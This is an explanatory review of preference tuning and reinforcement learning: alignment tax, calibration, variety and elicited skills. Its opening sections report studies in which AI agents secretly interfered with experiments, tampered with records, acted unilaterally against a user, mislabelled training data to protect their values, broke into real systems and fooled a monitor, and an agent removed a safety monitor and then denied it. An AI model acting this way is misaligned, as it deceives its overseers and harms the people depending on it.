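Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on the older agentic tests, and Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since. Models still misbehave in newer scenarios. Lynch and colleagues searched for simulated situations in which current agents would misbehave, then ran each model 20 times in the ones they found.

In the research lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. In another scenario, an agent was asked to help a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.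 In some runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop, although refusing to continue would have been enough. The figures aren't a fair ranking of the models because the researchers developed the scenarios by testing them on particular models.

They also found that models can mislabel transcripts when told how the labels will be used in training, which could affect feedback itself. They asked models whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an instruction in transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always no. When the prompt warned that an honest label would train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to the wrong label instead, the error rate was 3.3%. Four models from other developers were wrong between 1% and 14% of the time under the first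 warning, though the refusals concerned values that Claude models may be especially inclined to protect. A stricter definition of the labels removed most of the errors.

Language models now provide much of the feedback for preference tuning, so a model that skews its labels to protect a value could pass that value on without anyone choosing it. The study suggests that training on reasons carries a risk, because a model that acts on the reason for a rule may also decide when to set the rule aside. However, it doesn't show that such training caused the skewed labels.

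#### Incidents outside the laboratory

The exercises that lasted up to 34 hours caused real harm. Four Claude models were told to find hidden information on simulated targets and that they had no internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept asserting that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was not. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work.

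This failure differs from blackmail. The model needed an honest assessment of whether strangers were involved more than it needed a better principle about harming them, and many hours of pursuing a goal seem to have biased that assessment. Its written reasoning persuaded an automated monitor, which would have missed the incident. Human judges shown the same reasoning might have done no better, because people in earlier experiments readily approved of persuasive wrong answers.

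In a simulated version, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real one. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced it on a test kept out of training. Anthropic's earlier checks had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

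### Whether situations or reasons decide transfer

OpenAI now also puts judgement ahead of detailed instruction. In October 2026, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* set the goal that models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and is testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

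The main evidence for teaching reasons is the advice data, where better replies to the same range of questions cut misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%. Reasons should also help in principle, because an explanation can cover a whole class of cases, while a judgment of one action covers only that action.

The evidence for covering more situations in training is broader. Training on chat feedback left gaps in agentic work, which more varied prompts narrowed. Including tools helped even when they went unused. Models followed demonstrated rules far more reliably than described ones, and a few contrary examples outweighed a large library of principles. On present evidence, explaining the reasons for a behavior probably helps models generalize further from examples, but it is unlikely to replace examples of agents at work. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from combining the two.

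An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying coverage and reasons independently. Researchers would prepare four training sets from the same principles and correct decisions: conversations with and without reasons, and agentic tasks with and without reasons. They would add neutral detail to keep the lengths equal. A fifth set would pair each decision with a thoughtful explanation of something irrelevant, to check whether any careful writing has the same effect. Researchers would then test the models on agentic tasks unlike any in training. If coverage determines transfer, models trained on agentic tasks without reasons should outperform those trained on conversations with reasons. If reasons determine it, the models trained on conversations with reasons should do better.

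The test tasks should also include cases where a rule and the reason for it call for different actions. Suppose the examples show an assistant asking permission before it deletes a file, because deletion can't be undone. A model that learned the reason should also ask before sending a large payment, but need not ask before deleting a file that has a secure backup. A model that learned only to ask before deleting files would do the opposite in both cases. Each version would need several training runs and a few hundred test runs, since 20 runs could easily fail to distinguish a 15% rate of misbehaviour from 3%. Researchers should then repeat the tests after ordinary reinforcement learning and after adding a few contrary examples, as Baines and colleagues did.

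To apply the result to RLHF, people would have to give feedback by comparing pairs of answers that reach the same decision for good or bad reasons. They can favour a good explanation only if one of the two answers contains it, so this version would also show how much the method depends on what the model can already write.

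## Effects on variety, calibration and test scores

Preference tuning also changes abilities that the raters weren't judging. The same network produces every answer, so an update that makes a model's emails more polite can affect its arithmetic, its confidence in a fact or the number of different jokes it tells. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability on other tasks the alignment tax.

### Exam scores before and after tuning

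Ouyang and colleagues reported such losses for InstructGPT. RLHF alone lowered its scores on two reading tests, on French translation and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The final version added a text-prediction term to training, which reduced all of these losses. It scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still below it on reading and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. Even at 100 times its usual setting, the penalty did not restore the reading scores, and the model's answers received much lower reward.

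Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF on test scores depended on a model's size. Their small models got worse on a wide range of tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on almost all of them when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before RLHF. RLHF seems to have taught the large models what kind of answer the tests required, which they had previously picked up from the examples.

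RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of school and professional exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass exams came mainly from the initial training. But an average can hide gains in one subject and losses in another, and multiple-choice questions would not show any damage to longer answers.

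### Losses that depend on the task and the objective

Newer experiments hold the model and the data fixed and change only the training objective. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained copies with 11 different objectives on one set of comparisons labelled by a language model. The table shows three of the alternatives to DPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs, ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one loss, and R-DPO penalises length.

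| Preference training | Llama, general knowledge | Llama, school maths | Qwen, general knowledge | Qwen, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 49.2% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| DPO | 63.2% | 55.0% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| KTO | 62.9% | 53.4% | 76.4% | 85.0% |
| ORPO | 62.8% | 44.4% | 75.8% | 67.5% |
| R-DPO | 62.4% | 39.6% | 75.9% | 84.2% |

General knowledge scores barely changed under any objective, while maths scores rose or fell by several points. The maths test has about 1,300 questions, so chance could explain a difference of two or three points but not one of ten. R-DPO lowered Llama's score by almost ten points and raised Qwen's by two, so the objective alone isn't enough to predict the result.

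Qu and colleagues also rescored some publicly released Llama models on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge. The version without preference tuning scored 26.4%, the DPO version scored 16.3%, and the seven other preference-tuned versions also scored below the untuned one. Most of the preference-tuned versions beat the untuned one on older tests of conversation. Preference tuning can therefore appear to improve or worsen even conversation, depending on which judge is used.

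Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows that a single training run can reduce performance unevenly across tasks. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a form of DPO on 647 pairs of answers about company filings. Most of the pairs favoured a detailed answer of about 200 words over a shorter, vaguer one. An extra term in the loss function kept the preferred answers likely. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with strict formats, averaging over eight runs.

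Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0% at extracting three details from a passage, and from 98.8% to 95.2% at writing a command for a software tool. It fell much further, from 93.8% to 63.6%, at sorting requests into five named categories. Sometimes the model invented a category, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Sorting may have suffered most because it calls for a bare label, which is very unlike a 200-word answer, but three tasks on one small model, with artificial preferences, are too little evidence to establish this.

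Yuan also nearly reported a loss that hadn't happened. Partway through training, accuracy at extracting details seemed to drop to 61.6%, but it was 98.8% once the scoring program treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer. Some older reports of an alignment tax may include similar errors, where correct answers were marked wrong because the model wrote them in a new form.

A model that appears to have lost knowledge can also be failing to retrieve it. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models for the meaning of medical codes. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, chose the right description 54.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt told both models to work down through the hierarchy of codes first, the gap shrank from 24 points to 7. These results contradict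 the common view that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but weakens factual recall. They are weak evidence about the effects of human feedback, however, because reasoning models learn largely from answers that a program can check.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Researchers usually sort answers into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

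$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 50 questions and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident on another 50 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

GPT-4's base model was almost perfectly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After RLHF, the model's ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high, though its exam scores stayed the same.

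The training goal helps explain the change because it does not reward the model for matching an answer's probability to its chance of being right. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and these match how often each is right. If the reward model scores the likelier answer higher by $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies that answer's odds by $e$, which raises its probability to 86% even though it is still right only 70% of the time.

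The decline is common in newer models but not inevitable. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on five tasks, most of which involved predicting a particular person's choices. The chat versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated in all ten comparisons. Gemma's error in predicting answers to the World Values Survey, for example, rose from 0.015 to 0.223. Llama's chat version was better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks. The chat versions had gone through several kinds of training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the preference step.

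These figures come from the model's internal probabilities, which users rarely see. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence tuned models stated in words was often better calibrated than those probabilities. Calibration matters especially for agents because, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, an agent should act alone when it has good reason to be sure what its user wants and ask when it doesn't.

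### Why answers become less varied

In tests by Kirk and colleagues, summaries became much more alike after RLHF. The reweighting formula doesn't always have this effect. If 100 jokes had exactly the same score, their relative odds would not change, and the model would tell as wide a range of them as before. But scores are rarely equal, and a small penalty setting magnifies the differences. Optimisation therefore concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers, even when their lead reflects a trivial preference or an error.

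A bias in human judgement could make this worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour typical text, meaning text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the score as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which drops out.) Putting this score into the reweighting formula gives

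$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose three equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, they become 92%, 7% and 1%, so the joke that was already most likely dominates even though it is no better than the others.

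The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ with two different base models were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

That is reasonable evidence of a preference for typical text, but some of the preference may be justified. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one is often more predictable. The estimates also can't go directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The size of the effect on a trained model is therefore uncertain.

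If typicality bias is the cause, collecting more comparisons won't help, because a larger dataset would record the same bias more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point, but also finds that variety isn't always lost. Depending on the model and the data, answers can be more varied than they should be.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames the KL penalty instead. The penalty does two jobs with one setting, keeping the policy close to text the starting model finds likely and keeping its answers spread out. The proposed remedy gives each job its own setting. If $\beta$ stays as the weight on likely text and $a$ is the weight on spread, the ideal policy for the biased score above becomes

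$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{(\beta+\alpha)/a}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/a}$$

Setting $a$ to $\beta+\alpha$ brings the exponent back to 1 and cancels the typicality bias exactly. But it also divides the real merit of an answer by a larger number. In this simple model, restoring variety therefore makes training favour good answers less strongly, even when the developer knows the size of the bias.

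### Whether all models give the same answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that different companies' models converge on similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. Of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. Of the responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. The responses were even more concentrated on one idea than two clusters would suggest. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

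Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured similarity. The study converted answers to lists of numbers and treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, because answers to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11. Any two answers to the same prompt will score higher than 0.11. They found that same-prompt answers expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs passed 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of same-prompt pairs passed 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison implied.

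Neither study established how varied human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might also choose that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The studies also did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so the similarity could come from shared training text.

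### Counting only the good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among usable answers, because nonsense can also be extremely varied. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying an input but not what to do with it, and collected 32 programs per task. They considered a program usable if it ran without errors, and two programs different if they gave different outputs.

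By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more variety than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Their usable programs were more repetitive, but they wrote enough additional usable programs to make up for it. Suppose one model writes 20 usable programs in 100 attempts, 16 of them distinct, and another writes 80, 40 of them distinct. The second model is more repetitive but produces more than twice as many distinct programs.

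Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO on its own gave a statistically clear gain in usable variety for stories, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, but not for programs. The clear gain for programs came from models with a further stage of reinforcement learning. Those models belonged to the Tülu 3 family, whose developers used machine-checked rewards at that stage, so the gain can't be attributed to human preferences alone.

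Sorensen and colleagues found that the comparison can reverse when the prompt includes examples. They used 22 tasks whose answers a program could check and collected 100 answers to each. These are the average numbers of different valid answers across the three model families:

| Prompt | Base model | Chat model | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
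| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When the prompt contained only a description, the base models mostly failed to give valid answers, so the chat models did better even though they repeated themselves. Adding three examples fixed this, and the base models then did much better than the chat models. A tuned model works better for a user who types a single request, but a base model may work better for a developer who can supply examples and needs a thousand different test cases.

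### Adapting to examples in the prompt

The same study bears more directly on whether preference tuning makes a model adaptable. Examples in a prompt can draw on a skill the model already has, such as translation, or give it information it could not have known, such as how one person writes emails. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to use such new information in-context steerability. Liu's online tutors and carers would need it to adjust to a particular pupil or patient.

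The researchers put several examples from one source into the prompt, such as one person's survey answers, and had the model predict the next one. They tried three prompt formats for each chat model and kept the best. Across 76 comparisons of accuracy, the chat version did significantly worse than the base model in 35 and significantly better in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what the chat models were trained for. On ordinary tests of ability, the chat versions did better in 8 of 24 cases and worse in 2.

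The losses in accuracy could be small. Given a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's base model predicted the next one correctly 42.1% of the time and its chat version 40.4%. The probability assigned to the person's actual answer fell much more, typically from about 22% in the base model to less than 2% in the chat version. The chat version concentrated far more probability on its top guesses without becoming more accurate, which makes it harder for new examples to shift its predictions.

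Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create strong expectations that examples can't easily override, or that developers train too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. They didn't test either explanation, and the chat models had again gone through more than preference tuning. Still, the result narrows the claim that RLHF makes models more adaptable. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF helped on instructions with several steps, and InstructGPT could follow requests in languages it had rarely seen in tuning. Tuned models seem to be better at following explicit instructions but worse at learning from examples alone.

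### Consistency, and the price of more variety

A loss of variety isn't always a fault. Someone who asks about a drug dose should get the same answer as everyone else, and a company that puts a chatbot on its website wants to know roughly what it will write. Most users also see only one answer to each request, so they benefit if the model gives its best one every time. These are good reasons for consistency about facts and policy, but weaker reasons for telling the same joke repeatedly. They don't justify ignoring a user's examples, because that user has asked for something different.

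The easiest remedy for lost variety is a different prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes with their probabilities. A model that would tell the same joke in five separate conversations then has to produce a list. With this prompt, variety rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes, on a scale where 100 means completely different.

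Much of this gain came from asking for several answers at once. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already gave a score of 58.8, and the same change accounted for more than half of the improvement in poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities could even lower coverage. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage within 100 answers when simply asked for a list, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

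*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the prompt also lowered answer quality, as scored by an AI judge, by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 points for two larger ones. Having the models reason first removed nearly all of the loss for the smaller models and turned it into a slight gain for the larger ones.

Rewording a request can also reduce repetition, even without asking for a list. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the labelling model couldn't classify many of the new responses. The researchers didn't measure the metaphors' quality.

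Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including one that favors rare but high-quality answers when choosing training pairs and another that rewards novelty and surprise directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for unfamiliar continuations of a text. A small network predicts the model's internal state after each token. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one, it receives a bonus equal to the network's prediction error. The network learns as training goes on, so a continuation that was once surprising no longer brings a bonus.

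When four small models summarized Reddit posts, this method recovered between 8% and 51% of the variety in wording that ordinary RLHF had removed, but only 6% to 18% of the lost variety in meaning. Scores from the reward model stayed level or rose slightly, so the method did not appear to reduce quality. However, the policy had trained against that same reward model, so the scores might not have fallen even if the unusual answers were worse.

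Spectrum Tuning recovers more of what is lost in preference tuning, but with larger tradeoffs. It starts from the base model and skips preference tuning. The model is given a task description and a series of examples in random order, and learns to predict each output from what came before. The training data covers more than 90 tasks, including survey answers, poems and draws from random distributions. Since many outputs fit the same description, the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them and adjusting as examples arrive.

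The resulting models gave the most distinct valid answers under all three kinds of prompt and usually matched or beat the base models at adapting to examples. On general tests of ability, they scored close to the base models and below the chat models. On open-ended requests, they often ignored specific instructions such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that one model can't be best at both giving a single good answer and covering the whole range of valid answers, in which case developers would need to keep a separate model for each.

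## Whether the training adds new skills

Chat models beat their base models on many tasks. Preference tuning might give a model abilities it lacked, or it might only elicit abilities the model already had. The rankings used to train InstructGPT held at most 76 kilobytes of information, which points towards elicitation. Researchers have tested this more directly by trying to get the same behaviour with very little training or none.

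### Good answers from very little training

For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, with no human comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

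Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

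The comparison with DaVinci003 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two systems had different base models and the 65% includes ties. Crowd workers also preferred LIMA to a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples, which is a cleaner comparison. LIMA could hold a conversation without having seen one in its tuning data, and adding 30 example dialogues greatly improved this ability. But the crowd workers recorded only which answer they preferred, so the study can't show that 1,000 examples are enough for a model to answer hard questions correctly.

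In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) replaced training with a prompt that put general instructions and three worked examples before every request. The example answers acknowledged the question, listed details and ended with a friendly summary. On a test of 1,000 instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat their tuned versions. The tuned Mistral model had been trained with SFT, and the tuned Llama model with both SFT and RLHF.

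The researchers also looked at which words tuning changes. They had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model write answers, then checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same text so far. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were mainly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the two models agreed on the breed's name and weight.

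This shows that the two models share a lot of knowledge, but not that the base model would have reached the same answer alone. At every step, the base model was given the chat model's text to continue. In a 300-token answer, about 23 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and each of those has a probability of at most 25%, so the base model would write that exact answer less than once in 70 trillion tries. It could express the same content in other words, but the share of unchanged tokens doesn't measure how often it would.

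### Where a little training is not enough

Reasoning seems to need more than a change of format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 examples of the task itself, either school maths or questions that require several linked facts, worked far better than training it on 1,000 general examples from LIMA. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), earlier work found that style stops improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more.

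People disagree about the hypothesis partly because it never defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

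This is the length of the shortest program that gets the model to the target score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. Their tasks covered maths, translation and instruction following. Programs of up to 151 kilobytes, about twice the ceiling for InstructGPT's rankings, were enough for strong performance on some of them.

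In their comparison of models before and after tuning, base models could reach strong performance, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Tuned models reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. An ability can reasonably be described as already present if a paragraph of instructions brings it out. That description is much less convincing if bringing it out takes a gigabyte, because a 7-billion-parameter model is only about 14 gigabytes and a program that long could hold a good deal of skill of its own. The tuned models had received other training besides preference tuning, so these results don't show how much of the change came from human judgements.

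Tuning can also help a model recall facts it has stored but can't produce. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on obscure facts it had probably never seen. They tested it on well-known facts of other kinds that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Its recall rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

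The training contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have known them already. It started at 0% partly because the questions were chosen from those it had missed. A few correct answers would appear by luck, but the SFT result suggests that luck explains at most about one percentage point. Most of the gain depended on practice with fresh attempts, since recall reached only 3.4% when the model trained just on attempts it had made at the start. The training elicited knowledge the model already had, but changing the format of its answers would not have achieved the same gain.

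### Rewards that a program can check

Zhang and colleagues could reward correct recall because they knew the answers. Maths and programming allow the same approach on a large scale. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that DeepSeek's models received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, whereas rewards based on human preferences are subjective.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no worked solutions from people. As training went on, the model began to check its own work and to change its approach when stuck. A January 2025 preprint reported that its single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American school maths contest, rose from 15.6% before training to 71.0%.

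The version published that September reports 77.9%, according to Nature Asia, and 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which also had some human-supervised training. The contest has 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem. Human supervision seems to have added little to the maths score, though it may have helped in other ways.

Training with a checker can add more than training with a reward model because a checker produces new information about every attempt. Lambert reports that Beam, a model from Reflection AI, made more than 100 million attempts during reinforcement learning. If each attempt either passed or failed, 100 million results could carry up to 12.5 megabytes of information, about 160 times the maximum for InstructGPT's rankings. That is still far less than the size of the model, but developers can keep adding to it without hiring more judges.

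### What a model can solve in many tries

A better score in one attempt doesn't show that a model has a new ability, since it may have solved the same problems occasionally before. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (its pass@256). If training only makes a model more reliable, its base model should catch up when both get enough tries.

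Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with machine-checked rewards, on problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few tries at each, but the base models usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, the success rate on training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single try, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

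Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of tries and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of tries and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning raised its score at every number of tries, so the test can detect a real gain.

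Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school maths questions it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They have weaker evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions, because they analysed only two problems. A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is correct.

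#### Training on problems the model can't yet solve

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256. That extra training can still concentrate the model's answers on a few approaches and leave it unable to solve other problems.

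In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised the average success rate on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems.

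Some of the newly solved problems could have been solved by luck. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 tries, even without training. Stronger evidence of new skills is that training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

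A refined version of this approach worked best on AIME 2025. The base model scored 7.4% with one try and 53.3% with 256. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed these scores to 10.8% and 46.7%, while the new method reached 9.9% and 63.3%. The new method's ten-point gain over the base model at 256 tries equals three problems, and on three other tests its score with 256 tries was at most 0.4 points above the base model's. These results are good evidence that training doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but only modest evidence that training widens that range.

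#### Much longer training

Another reply is that early experiments stopped too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained on a wide range of tasks for much longer than usual and periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model. Their trained models beat the base models across many values of $k$, including on some tasks where the base models failed however many tries they had. The size of the gain depended on how long training lasted and how good the base model already was at the task.

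In the ideal reweighting formula, resetting the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. One round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, so two rounds multiply it by $e^{2r/\beta}$, the same as one round with $\beta$ halved. In practice, though, rewarding partial progress first may let a long run reach very rare solutions.

Longer training has limits too. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply continuing a run led to a sharp drop in programming scores, so the researchers reset it. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and performance stagnated or began to decline.

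### Skills built from simpler ones

The clearest evidence for new skills comes from experiments in which researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. For example, reversing a word and then doubling each letter turns "cat" into "ttaacc".

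The model learned to carry out combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two operations. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the same data as text produced none of these results. The skill also did not appear when Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single operations, so the model needed practice at combining them.

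That requirement may explain why *OMEGA* (2025) found much less. *OMEGA* trained models on separate maths skills, and they often got over 69% accuracy on each. But they usually failed on problems that needed two skills together, which the training data deliberately left out. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on tasks that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

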